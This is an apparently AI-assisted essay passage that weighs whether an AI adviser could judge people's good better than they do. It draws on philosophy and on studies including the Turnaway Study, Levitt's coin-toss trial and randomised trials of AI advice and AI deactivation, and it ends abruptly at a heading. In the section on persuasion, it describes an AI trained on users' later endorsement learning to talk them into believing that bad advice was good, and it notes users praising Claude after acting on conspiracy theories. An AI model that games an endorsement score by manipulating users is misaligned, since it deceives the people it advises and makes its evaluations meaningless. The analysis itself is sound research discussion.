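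Researchers almost never see the results of both options in a choice like this. The Turnaway Study came unusually close by following women who sought abortions at 30 American clinics. Some obtained an abortion, while others were turned away because they arrived too late in pregnancy. Over the next five years, Corinne Rocca and colleagues asked both groups for their views on the abortion they had sought.

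| | About a week later | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Had an abortion: said it was the right decision | 97.5% | 99% |
| Clinic turned them away: still wished they could have had one | 65% | 4% |

*Estimates from Rocca and colleagues' papers of 2020 (first row) and 2021 (second row).*

Among the women whom clinics had turned away, the share who still wished for the abortion had already dropped to 12% soon after the birth. Someone who saw only the first row could conclude that having the abortion was better for these women, while the second row alone could lead to the opposite conclusion. Taken together, the women's later endorsements support neither conclusion. They also have no bearing on whether abortion is right or wrong.

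A little arithmetic shows how much the two paths overlap. If a share *a* of people would endorse one path after taking it, and a share *b* would endorse the other, then

share who would endorse whichever path they took ≥ a + b − 1

With 0.99 and 0.96, the formula gives at least 95%. The true figure could be lower, because the formula assumes that the two groups differ only in the path they took. Women were not randomly assigned to arrive in time, many eligible women declined to take part, and others left the study before the end. The two groups also answered different questions. A woman may stop wishing that she had had an abortion without thinking that she is better off for being denied one. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect from Harman's argument.

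Harman argues that one choice can be better than another even if the person would be glad of either. The fourteen-year-old will be glad of her child if she has one now, and glad of a different child if she waits until her twenties, but waiting is still much the better choice. Asking how glad people are doesn't help either. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She will be passionately glad if she has the child and only mildly glad that she was sensible if she doesn't, so the worse decision would get the higher score on a scale from 1 to 7.

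Harman thinks later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was the better one. When she stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film and is glad of it the next day, she is glad because the evening was better spent. Gladness is not good evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. So later endorsement should work quite well for scoring an AI's advice on which laptop to buy or whether to start a tax return early. It is least reliable for advice on marriage, children and moves to distant cities, because those choices change whom people love and who they are.

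### When the choice changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a similar difficulty in a different way. Harman thinks the fourteen-year-old can see in advance which option is better, but Paul considers choices where the person can't, because they lead to what she calls transformative experiences. Such an experience teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and changes what she cares about most.

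*Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) asks whether experts can make up for what a person can't know before a change. They can help to some extent. If scientists know that people like you end up happier after the change, you should listen to them. But you may still not understand what you are choosing. Telling a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour brings him no closer to knowing what green looks like. An AI that had read a million accounts of moving to a city would be in the scientists' position. It could tell a bookkeeper considering the move how people like her tend to judge it afterwards.

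Paul then asks why those answers should carry weight. In an example from her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), vampires love being vampires. If becoming a vampire is what makes people glad to be one, their gladness is not independent evidence that the change is right for someone who is still human. She makes the same point about lobotomy patients, who seem very content afterwards, though nobody thinks that is a good reason to have a lobotomy.

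The lobotomy is the weaker example, because the operation damages the ability to judge, and any sensible version of later endorsement would exclude people in that condition. The vampire is harder to exclude, because he has lived both lives and reasons as well as before, although he now cares about different things.

Paul herself thinks such choices are about what kind of person to become. A woman may decide not to have children even if she would be happier as a parent, because she prefers to remain who she is, and in Paul's view she need not be overlooking anything about herself. This matters for the superiority claim, because an AI might correctly predict that the woman would be glad to be a mother, and she might accept the prediction and still refuse. The AI would then be better than she was at predicting her future answers, but it would be hard to say that it was a better judge of her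 good.

This objection is stronger the more the move would change the bookkeeper. Most people who change cities keep their tastes and go on loving their parents, so someone who has moved is a much better witness for her than a vampire is for a human. Some people do change beyond recognition, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the reports of everyone who has made a change.

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concedes that the standard gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people may be happy with whichever option they took. It suggests that measures of welfare might settle the matter, but raises serious questions about whether the goods in two such lives can be compared at all.

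Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is possible to imagine parenthood beforehand, and that even if it weren't, a woman could decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking about details of the parent's life, such as "How often do you see your friends?" or "What are your evenings like?". Love for a child is less likely to determine those answers than the answer to "Are you glad you did it?".

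Unlike someone who predicts her own gladness, an AI adviser tells another person that she will be glad. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines this version of the argument and retells a story about an old French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this, perhaps because he had been glad of the same treatment himself, but he was still obviously wrong to break his son's legs.

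Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one path. An adviser may appeal to how someone will feel later, but only after considering how that person would feel on every relevant path. The clown is grateful that his father took a hammer to his legs, but he would hardly have reproached his father for sparing them, so his gratitude does not justify the injury.

Howard and Harman disagree about one of Harman's main examples, in which parents decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. Harman holds that growing up deaf is worse for the child, while Howard sees no sufficient reason to believe this. But both reject the argument that the parents should refuse the implant because they will be glad they did. One can therefore deny that being glad about a choice afterwards proves it was right, without first settling which life is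 better.

### Remembering and being talked round

Even when a choice hasn't changed what someone cares about, her memory may favour it. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with a list of good and bad features. In a later memory test, people tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice-supportive memory.

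In *Memory Attributions for Choices* (2007), Linda Henkel and Mather misled some people about which option they had picked. Those people's memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen, which suggests that people don't just remember best what they liked about an option in the first place. If the same thing happens over years, the bookkeeper will compare the city she knows with a home town that has become duller in her memory than it ever was. These were small choices in a laboratory, though, and the effect may not be large enough to reverse a verdict on three years of someone's life.

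Persuasion is a more serious danger with AI, because the AI may still be talking to the person when she is asked to judge its advice. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps talking to the AI every evening. It tells her when she is lonely that everyone finds the first winter hard, and when her boss praises her, it reminds her that this would never have happened at home. After three years, her endorsement may partly reflect how well the AI has defended its advice.

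A developer who trained an AI to earn people's later endorsement could unintentionally encourage it to persuade them that bad advice was good. If an AI gives good advice to 60 people out of 100 and bad advice to the other 40, and all of them can tell which they got, it scores 60%. If it then convinces 30 of the 40 that their advice was good, it scores 90%, though its advice is no better. Some users kept praising Claude after acting on conspiracy theories, which suggests that something like this can happen even when no one intends it.

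Harman gives an example of an endorsement that rests on false information. She imagines an expedition on which she will find misleading evidence that convinces her she has made an important discovery. She will be glad she went, but if she knows all this in advance, she has no reason to go. Similarly, if an AI keeps reassuring a user with falsehoods, the user's later approval rests on false information.

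An AI can raise a person's endorsement of a choice without deceiving her. If it helps the bookkeeper find a choir and she enjoys the city more, her life there has improved, and a hedonist would say the same if the AI only cheered her up. The problem is when the AI changes what she says about her life without changing the life, or does so by hiding something from her. One rough check is to have someone else make the best case for having stayed, then ask her whether she still endorses the move.

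### What a better follow-up could do

Researchers can ask part of the question before anyone knows the result. If the bookkeeper's new firm goes bankrupt after six months, she may well blame the advice, even if nobody could have foreseen the bankruptcy. If a researcher asks her two weeks after the advice, before she moves, the pleasure of a flattering conversation has had time to fade and bad luck has not yet affected her view. But she still knows no more about life in the city than she did when she asked for advice, so her answer can't show that she was wrong about it.

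Having her write down her expectations before the move is more useful. She might note how often she expects to see her father, how lonely she expects to be, and what would make her call the move a mistake. Three years later, the researcher can compare her verdict with what she wrote, rather than with what she remembers expecting. If she wrote that seeing him less than once a month would be a mistake, and she now sees him twice a year and is delighted, then either she has learned something or her standards have changed. The researcher can't tell which from the record, but wouldn't know about the discrepancy without it.

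A person's answer can also change over time, so it helps to ask at several dates. In the Turnaway Study, the share of women denied an abortion who still wished they had had one fell from 65% to 12% and then to 4%, so a researcher who asked only once could have reported any of these numbers. Asking repeatedly also answers part of Sugden's objection, because it shows whether a person's verdict changes with her circumstances. The researchers should decide which date counts before they see any answers, and someone other than the AI should ask the questions. These steps don't help with people who would be glad either way. The women who had abortions gave almost the same answer for five years, and a person who had become a vampire might also give the same answer each time.

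For that, researchers need people on both paths who were alike to begin with. Most people who choose to move expected to like it, so it means little that they are gladder than people who stayed. Suppose several hundred people who can't decide whether to move agree to let a lottery choose for them. After three years, 90% of those who moved are glad they moved, and 70% of those who stayed are glad they stayed. The lottery made the two groups similar, so the formula from the Turnaway example applies, and it can be extended to everyone in the trial.

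| How the person would answer | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Glad on either path | 60% | 70% |
| Glad only if they moved | 20% | 30% |
| Glad only if they stayed | 0% | 10% |
| Glad on neither path | 0% | 10% |

*What follows from a made-up trial in which 90% of movers and 70% of stayers are glad.*

The people in the second row matter most for advice. They would be glad if they moved and not glad if they stayed, so their answers can't come from a habit of endorsing whatever happened. Harman finds this pattern much harder to explain away than gladness about one choice considered alone. She leaves open whether it could still mislead. People can reasonably come to love a choice that wasn't best for them, so they might also reasonably come to hate one that was.

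An AI that told everyone in this trial to move would score 90% on later endorsement, but at least 60 of those 90 points would come from people who would have been just as glad to stay. We also can't tell from the lottery which people those are. If the bookkeeper had taken part, moved, and said three years later that she was glad, the move might have made the difference, but it is at least twice as likely that she would have said the same about staying.

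## Randomised trials that measure what happens to people

Researchers can also use a lottery between moving and staying without asking anyone to judge the choice. They can measure an outcome, such as mood or loneliness, in both groups and compare the averages.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose 100 people get a job offer like the bookkeeper's. Half are outgoing and half are homebodies. A year later, they would rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 as follows.

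| | If they move | If they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outgoing people | 8 | 7 |
| 50 homebodies | 5 | 6 |

*A made-up example.*

If everyone chooses well, the outgoing people move and score 8, and the homebodies stay and score 6. A researcher who used this two-point gap to advise the next person would overstate the benefit of moving. One of the two points exists only because the movers would have been more satisfied wherever they lived, and moving would lower a homebody's score.

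Now let a coin decide who moves. Each group will contain about as many outgoing people as homebodies, so the movers average 6.5 and so do the stayers. The comparison is now fair, because the stayers show how the movers would have fared, on average, if they had stayed. Statisticians call the difference between the groups an estimate of the average treatment effect:

average effect = average outcome if everyone moved − average outcome if everyone stayed

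Here the average effect is zero, even though moving makes a difference to all 100 people. We also cannot work out from the average whether the bookkeeper is one of the homebodies.

An AI that advised everyone to move would leave the average at 6.5, while one that could distinguish the outgoing people from the homebodies would raise it to 7. To detect that skill, researchers would have to randomise who gets the advice rather than who moves. Even a perfect adviser would add nothing in this example, because people who choose for themselves already average 7. An AI can improve on people's own choices only where they make mistakes, so it helps to know whether they make any.

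### A coin toss for people who couldn't decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports the closest test of this. In January 2013 Levitt, an economist, launched a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote their own. They rated their happiness and how likely they were to make the change, and then a virtual coin landed at random. Heads usually meant making the change, which the site encouraged people to do within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long.

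Levitt surveyed the participants after two months and after six, without reminding them how the coin had landed. About 30% had also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed as a check on their answers. He had 22,511 usable tosses. Among the important questions, the most popular was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686).

He wanted people in doubt because results for anyone else would be hard to use. If a researcher could force 500 randomly chosen couples to divorce, many would be devastated, and the results wouldn't show whether divorce is a mistake for a couple on the verge of it. Economic theory also makes a clear prediction about people in doubt. Someone who can't decide between two options presumably expects to be about equally well off with either. If such people judge their prospects without bias, those who get heads should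 end up as happy, on average, as those who get tails.

On important decisions, people whose coin came up heads, which meant making a change, were happier six months later than people who got tails. They were also more likely to say that they had made the correct decision and would make it again. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing the change whenever you cannot decide.

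The satisfaction result also bears on later endorsement, because people's habit of approving of whatever they have done can't explain a difference between the groups.

### How much the coin could reveal

Plenty of people ignored the coin. In the working paper that preceded the article, Levitt (2016) reports that people's actions on important decisions matched the coin in 56.1% of cases after two months. If the coin had no influence, the figure would be 50%. When half the tosses are heads, we can convert the match rate into the coin's effect on behaviour:

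difference in the share who made the change = 2 × match rate − 1

That gives 2 × 0.561 − 1 = 0.122. Out of every 100 people, about 12 would make the change if they got heads but not if they got tails. The other 88 would do the same thing either way, assuming nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the coin indicated.

Any difference in happiness between the two groups must therefore come from those 12. To estimate what the change did for them, economists divide:

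effect of making the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / 0.122

If the people who got heads were 0.2 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10 than those who got tails, for example, the change would have raised happiness by about 1.6 points on average among people whose choice depended on the coin. Economists call this the method of instrumental variables, and it works only if the coin affects happiness solely by influencing people's choices. Dividing by 0.122 multiplies every error by about eight, so if getting tails disappointed people by 0.05 points on average, the estimate would be 0.4 points too high. Few people are likely to still be disappointed by a virtual coin toss after six months, but a small bias from some other source would be multiplied in the same way.

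Missing answers are a likelier source of bias. Levitt collected 13,935 surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. At least 64% of the tosses have no six-month survey, though the six-month surveys provide his strongest evidence on happiness. Someone who quit her job after getting heads and regretted it might not answer the survey. Levitt considers several such biases. He thinks the coin's effect on behaviour may be smaller than it appears, but sees less reason to suspect a strong bias in the effect on happiness. He also warns that the participants were far from representative, since many of them heard about the site through his podcast and blog, and that they reported their own happiness.

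Part of the effect could be due to timing, if people who got heads were happier because they stopped dithering sooner. Across all the questions, the coin's influence was slightly weaker at six months than at two, because some people who got tails had made the change by then. On important decisions, however, the share of people whose choice matched the coin hardly fell, from 56.1% to 55.8%, so timing probably explains little of the result for those.

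Even if the estimates are right, people who stayed put may not have been mistaken. The prediction of equal happiness assumes that people weigh only happiness. Suppose the bookkeeper can't decide because the city would make her happier but she thinks her father needs her. If a thousand people in her position flipped a coin, those who got heads would be happier, even though nobody in either group had misjudged anything. Levitt acknowledges that self-reported happiness is only a stand-in for what economists call utility, roughly how well a choice serves everything the person cares about. People who got heads were also more likely to call their decision correct, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

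We also learn little from the study about moving house. Only 762 tosses were about whether to move, and according to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), the coin did not seem to influence those decisions. If it changed nobody's decision, the formula would involve dividing by zero. The evidence is better on quitting a job, which the bookkeeper would also be doing.

Levitt's result is weak support for the superiority claim. If undecided people are too cautious, an AI that told all of them to make the change would improve their lives on average, and so would do better than they do, but the fixed rule "when in doubt, change" would do just as well. The AI would have learned a useful fact about people in general, but not which of them would be better off staying as they are.

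### Twenty minutes with an AI adviser

Levitt randomised what people were supposed to do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomised whether an AI advised them. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the British population, and ran the trial as follows:

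1. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being. They chose one topic from health, careers and relationships and answered some questions about their own situation.
2. The researchers assigned them at random to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.
3. In eight of the groups, participants discussed a personal issue. The researchers varied the model's instructions between these groups, so that it did or didn't put special weight on safety, did or didn't aim for advice people could act on, and did or didn't see the participant's answers.
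4. The ninth group was the control. Its members talked with GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests.
5. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed any advice.

About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, and there was no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. The trial is much stronger than Levitt's study in this respect.

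In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group had advice to follow because GPT-4o also gave them suggestions about their hobbies, about 0.4 per exchange.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, including ones on depression, anxiety and mood, into a single score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where they had started. This is not very worrying, since talking about a personal problem, such as a failing marriage, is bound to be less cheerful than talking about a hobby, such as gardening. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the researchers found no lasting gain from the advice.

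The trial's size is not a good explanation for its finding no effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, as scores of this kind usually do, the interval makes an average gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. (The standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) For example, if advice had improved the well-being of one person in ten by half a standard deviation and done nothing for the other nine, the average gain would have been 0.05, just outside the interval.

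A zero average could also hide large gains for some people and large losses for others, as in the example of the homebodies. Luettgau and colleagues checked for such losses using the depression and anxiety questionnaires, which have established cut-offs for clinical concern. About 6–8% of participants crossed a cut-off into the range of concern or got reliably worse, and the rates were very similar in every group. So the advice doesn't seem to have caused serious harm to a minority, at least not of a kind these questionnaires detect.

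An expanded version of the paper, dated 26 August 2026, covers 6,474 British adults and two more models. Two Japanese accounts give its main figures: a news article by 山下 (2026), *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, and a longer summary on a personal website, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026).

| | First version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
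| Advice groups: said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
| Hobby group: said they followed the advice | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Lasting well-being gain over the hobby group | None found | None found |
| Potentially harmful replies, before filtering | 0.09% | 0.33% |

*Figures from Luettgau and colleagues, 山下 and ぱふぅ家のホームページ.*

The result was the same for all three models. Gemini 3 Pro is considerably newer than GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, but its advice did people no more good.

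People followed health advice in 70.9% of cases, relationship advice in 64.5% and career advice in 61.4%. These rates are all lower than the overall figures, so the researchers probably calculated them differently. People were only a little more careful when more was at stake, and more than 65% followed advice that an automated grader had classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

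The last row of the table is a reason for caution in applying these findings to ordinary chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues trained a separate model on professionals' ratings of good and harmful advice, and used it to screen every reply before the participant saw it. Without this filter, 73 of the 6,474 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Commercial chatbots don't come with this particular filter, and their users may talk to them for months.

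### Why it matters who follows the advice

At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was 1.00 in the advice groups and 0.98 in the control group, which received tips about hobbies, so people were just as pleased with the hobby tips. Without that comparison, a company surveying only its own users might have advertised the gap as a benefit of its advice. The wording also presupposes that the person followed some advice, so the low ratings from people who hadn't are unsurprising.

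The well-being scores have the same pattern. People who followed personal advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but the corresponding difference in the control group was 0.17.

These comparisons are not randomised, because the participants who were randomly assigned to get advice chose for themselves whether to follow it. Suppose 50 of 100 people are ready to change something in their lives and will improve by two points whatever anyone tells them, while the other 50 won't improve at all. The advice has no effect, but 40 of the people who are ready to change follow it, and so do 10 of the others.

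| | Ready to change | Not ready | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 40 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Didn't follow it | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |

*A made-up example in which the advice has no effect.*

People who followed the advice improved 1.2 points more than those who didn't, although the advice had no effect on anyone. Luettgau and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They add that some participants may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. Nobody checked what participants had actually done.

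The randomised comparison that looks best for the AI is between models that were given participants' questionnaire answers and models that weren't. This personalisation raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. It probably improved well-being in some way other than getting more people to follow the advice, perhaps by making the advice itself better or by making people feel understood. Only about 4 more people in 100 followed the advice, and if they accounted for the whole gain, each of them would have had to improve by about 1.2, which is eleven times the gap between people who followed the advice and people who didn't. Even so, people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies.

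Personalisation may matter more in real life, since a chatbot with a memory can draw on hundreds of earlier conversations, while GPT-4o had a few questionnaires. *Tailored to you* (2026) builds on this work by studying how personalisation affects people over time. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly. So the high rates in the British trial don't mean people will do anything an AI suggests.

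### What the comparison with small talk leaves out

The trial found that AI advice didn't leave people better off than a chat with the same AI about hobbies. The common summary, that AI advice doesn't make people better off, is fair in that sense. The trial can't show whether the AI's judgment is better than the person's own, because the researchers didn't record what participants would have done without the AI.

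Suppose the bookkeeper takes part while leaning towards staying in her job. GPT-4o suggests that she stay, and three weeks later she reports that she followed its advice. She counts towards the 75.6%, although the AI changed nothing. She would have counted the same way if it had suggested leaving and she had resigned. Participants were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which is some evidence that not everyone was simply doing what they had planned. But we can't tell how often the AI and the participant disagreed, and only disagreements can test the superiority claim. A trial that randomised only cases of disagreement would be more informative.

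The control group still provides a rough comparison. Its members, who talked about their hobbies, also had health problems, jobs and relationships, and they dealt with them over the next few weeks without the trial's advice. If GPT-4o's judgment had been far better than theirs, and three quarters of the people it advised had acted on its advice, we would expect the advice groups to have done better than the control group. They didn't, which is some evidence against a large advantage.

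This result is not strong evidence, because the trial had little chance of detecting the benefits of good advice. Participants had one conversation, mostly about fairly minor problems, and the researchers measured the results within three weeks. If the bookkeeper had accepted the job in the city, she might still have been working out her notice when the last questionnaire arrived, feeling the stress of the move but not yet its benefits. Good advice about a pension might not affect her well-being for thirty years. Helping someone sleep a little better will also barely change a score that combines ten questionnaires. A longer trial would allow more time for benefits to appear, but it would need many more participants to detect the same benefit, because people's lives vary more for other reasons as the years pass.

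### Two weeks without AI

A person can be wrong about her good in her everyday habits as well as in major decisions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied the habit of using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

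Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group, compared with the one-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

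This result is surprising because these people did not mainly want company from ChatGPT, although about four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues think that an AI assistant displaces other people even when the task has nothing to do with friendship. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to other people like this, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day didn't benefit more from giving it up. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because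 the assistant had become part of their routines.

The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The p-value for loneliness was 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had announced two main hypotheses in advance, about loneliness and emotional state, and tested each separately. The simplest correction for testing two hypotheses is to double the p-value, which gives 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

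Unequal dropout is a bigger concern. By the end of the experiment, 14% of the two-week group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, probably because the bonus for going without AI was $80 for two weeks and only $5.71 for one day. The difference between the groups would disappear if the missing quarter of the one-day group had become about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and the people who left the two-week group were typical of it. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout and got similar estimates, but such adjustments can only account for characteristics the researchers recorded.

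If we accept the result, these people had chosen a habit that left them slightly lonelier. An AI that advised them to use it less would have gone against their choice but, on average, been right about their loneliness. It's less clear that it would have been right about their good. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being during the two weeks, and they note that two earlier studies that followed AI users over a similar period also found little change in well-being. At the follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, but the groups still didn't differ significantly in emotional state or the other measures of well-being. The participants may have gained some company and confidence but lost some help, and it's hard to say whether they were better off overall.

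An economist would measure how much people value using AI by what they would have to be paid to give it up. Everyone in the experiment had agreed beforehand to go without AI for $40 a week, so its help was presumably worth no more than that to them. But this condition excluded anyone who would have asked for more, and those people would lose the most by giving up AI.

At the follow-up, people who had gone two weeks without AI reported using it less than the one-day group did. If they really were using it less, that would be a kind of later endorsement, expressed in behaviour. However, in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The two-week group may have cut down by too little for the records to show it, or they may have thought they were using ChatGPT less than they really were.

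Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of having an AI assistant at all, which is separate from the quality of its advice. If the bookkeeper asks an AI about the job offer, she may get a better answer than her oldest friend would have given, but she may not ring her friend. Luettgau and colleagues could not have detected that loss of contact, because their control group also spent 20 minutes talking to an AI.

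## Which outcome should count

Among the Americans who gave up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell but emotional state did not change significantly. People who think loneliness matters most will conclude that the AI had been bad for them, while people who care only about how they felt will conclude that it made no clear difference. Similarly, if a researcher visits the bookkeeper a year after the move and finds her richer, sleeping worse and slightly more satisfied with her life, the AI's score depends on whether the researcher counts money, sleep or life satisfaction.

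### What the instruments record

| Instrument | What people report or researchers record | Theory that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied they are with life as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | Desire theories |
| Momentary feeling | How they feel right now, several times a day | Hedonism |
| Symptom scales | How often they have slept badly, felt hopeless and so on | Hedonism, or a list that includes health |
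| Purpose | Whether their life seems meaningful and directed | A list that includes meaning or achievement |
| Health records | Illness, hospital stays, length of life | A list that includes health |
| Income | Earnings | Desire theories, since money helps people get what they want |

None of these matches is exact. A desire theorist cares whether people get what they want, which is different from feeling satisfied. The bookkeeper may be satisfied only because she wrongly believes her old friends miss her. Purpose questionnaires have a similar weakness, because a man who devotes his life to a fraud he believes in can get full marks.

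Symptom scales have a different limit. The PHQ-9, a common scale for depression, asks how often nine problems have bothered someone in the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3. It is good at distinguishing people who are ill from those who are not. But if the bookkeeper would score 1 out of 27 in either town, the scale can't show that she would be much happier in one of them.

The choice of instrument can greatly affect advice about pay. According to *Inequality and Social Rank*, income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on emotional well-being. *The Money Buffer Effect in China* cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's finding that people's evaluations of their lives rose with income, while their emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later asked people about their feelings at random moments and found no such plateau. Together,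 he and Kahneman traced part of the disagreement to the earlier questions, which distinguished degrees of unhappiness better than degrees of happiness. So even two researchers who both measure feelings could disagree about whether the bookkeeper's extra third of pay counts for a lot, a little or nothing.

Some economists would rather avoid such questions. Kevin Lang, for example, told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and morbidity. These make sense for a country, but a trial of AI advice would rarely detect a change in them. Britain has roughly 11 suicides per 100,000 people a year, so even in a trial with 6,474 participants we would expect fewer than one a year.

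### Less upset, but just as lonely

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) shows how two reasonable measures can give different answers about the same chatbot. The trial, at the University of British Columbia, randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

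The students answered a short survey every day and completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the other groups.

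Sam failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and by the end, a third of the students with human partners had exchanged contact details.

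The trial has some limits. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have given them a head start, and most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. The students reported their mood soon after a chat and their loneliness at the end of two weeks, so we can't tell whether Sam improved mood but not loneliness, or whether any benefit wore off quickly.

A developer who had measured only mood could have reported a success. A hedonist could partly agree, since two weeks of slightly better evenings are worth something. An objective-list theorist would give more weight to the new friendships. If the researchers had combined mood and loneliness into one score, as Luettgau and colleagues did with ten questionnaires, the result would have depended on the weight they gave each measure.

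### Choosing the less happy option

People don't always choose the option they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of imaginary options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In one scenario, two jobs differ only in pay and hours. One pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows less sleep.

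Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but with systematic exceptions. Expected sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices beyond how happy they expected to be.

The exceptions can look like mistakes. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people are poor at predicting their own happiness because they don't realise how quickly they get used to changes. They therefore chase higher incomes that add little to their happiness once their basic needs are met.

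That may well explain many bad choices, but it doesn't quite explain these. A woman who overestimates how much she will enjoy $140,000 will predict that the better-paid job will make her happier, and then choose it. Her two answers will agree, even though both are wrong. In the exceptions, people chose an option they expected to make them less happy. If this was a mistake, it must have happened between the prediction and the choice, for example because someone took the higher salary out of habit.

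They may instead have wanted something besides happiness. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists have misinterpreted what people want, and notes that even very well-informed people don't always put happiness first. A father might take the $140,000 job to pay for his daughter's education, and that might be the right choice even though it would leave him tired and a little miserable.

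One way to separate the two explanations is to point out the discrepancy to the man and ask him again. If he says he hadn't thought about the sleep and would now take the other job, he made a mistake by his own standards. If he says he knew and still wants the money for his daughter, a happiness questionnaire leaves out something he cares about. It is easy to choose nobly when the choice is imaginary, so it would also help to ask about real choices.

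Suppose an AI always recommends whatever will make a person happiest, and always predicts this correctly. Among people who also predict correctly, it will disagree with exactly those who want something else more than happiness. If researchers score the choices by mood, the AI's recommendation will beat these people's own choice every time. If the bookkeeper expects to be happier in the city but wants to stay for her father's sake, the AI will get credit for telling her to leave him.

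### Why average happiness can depend on the scale

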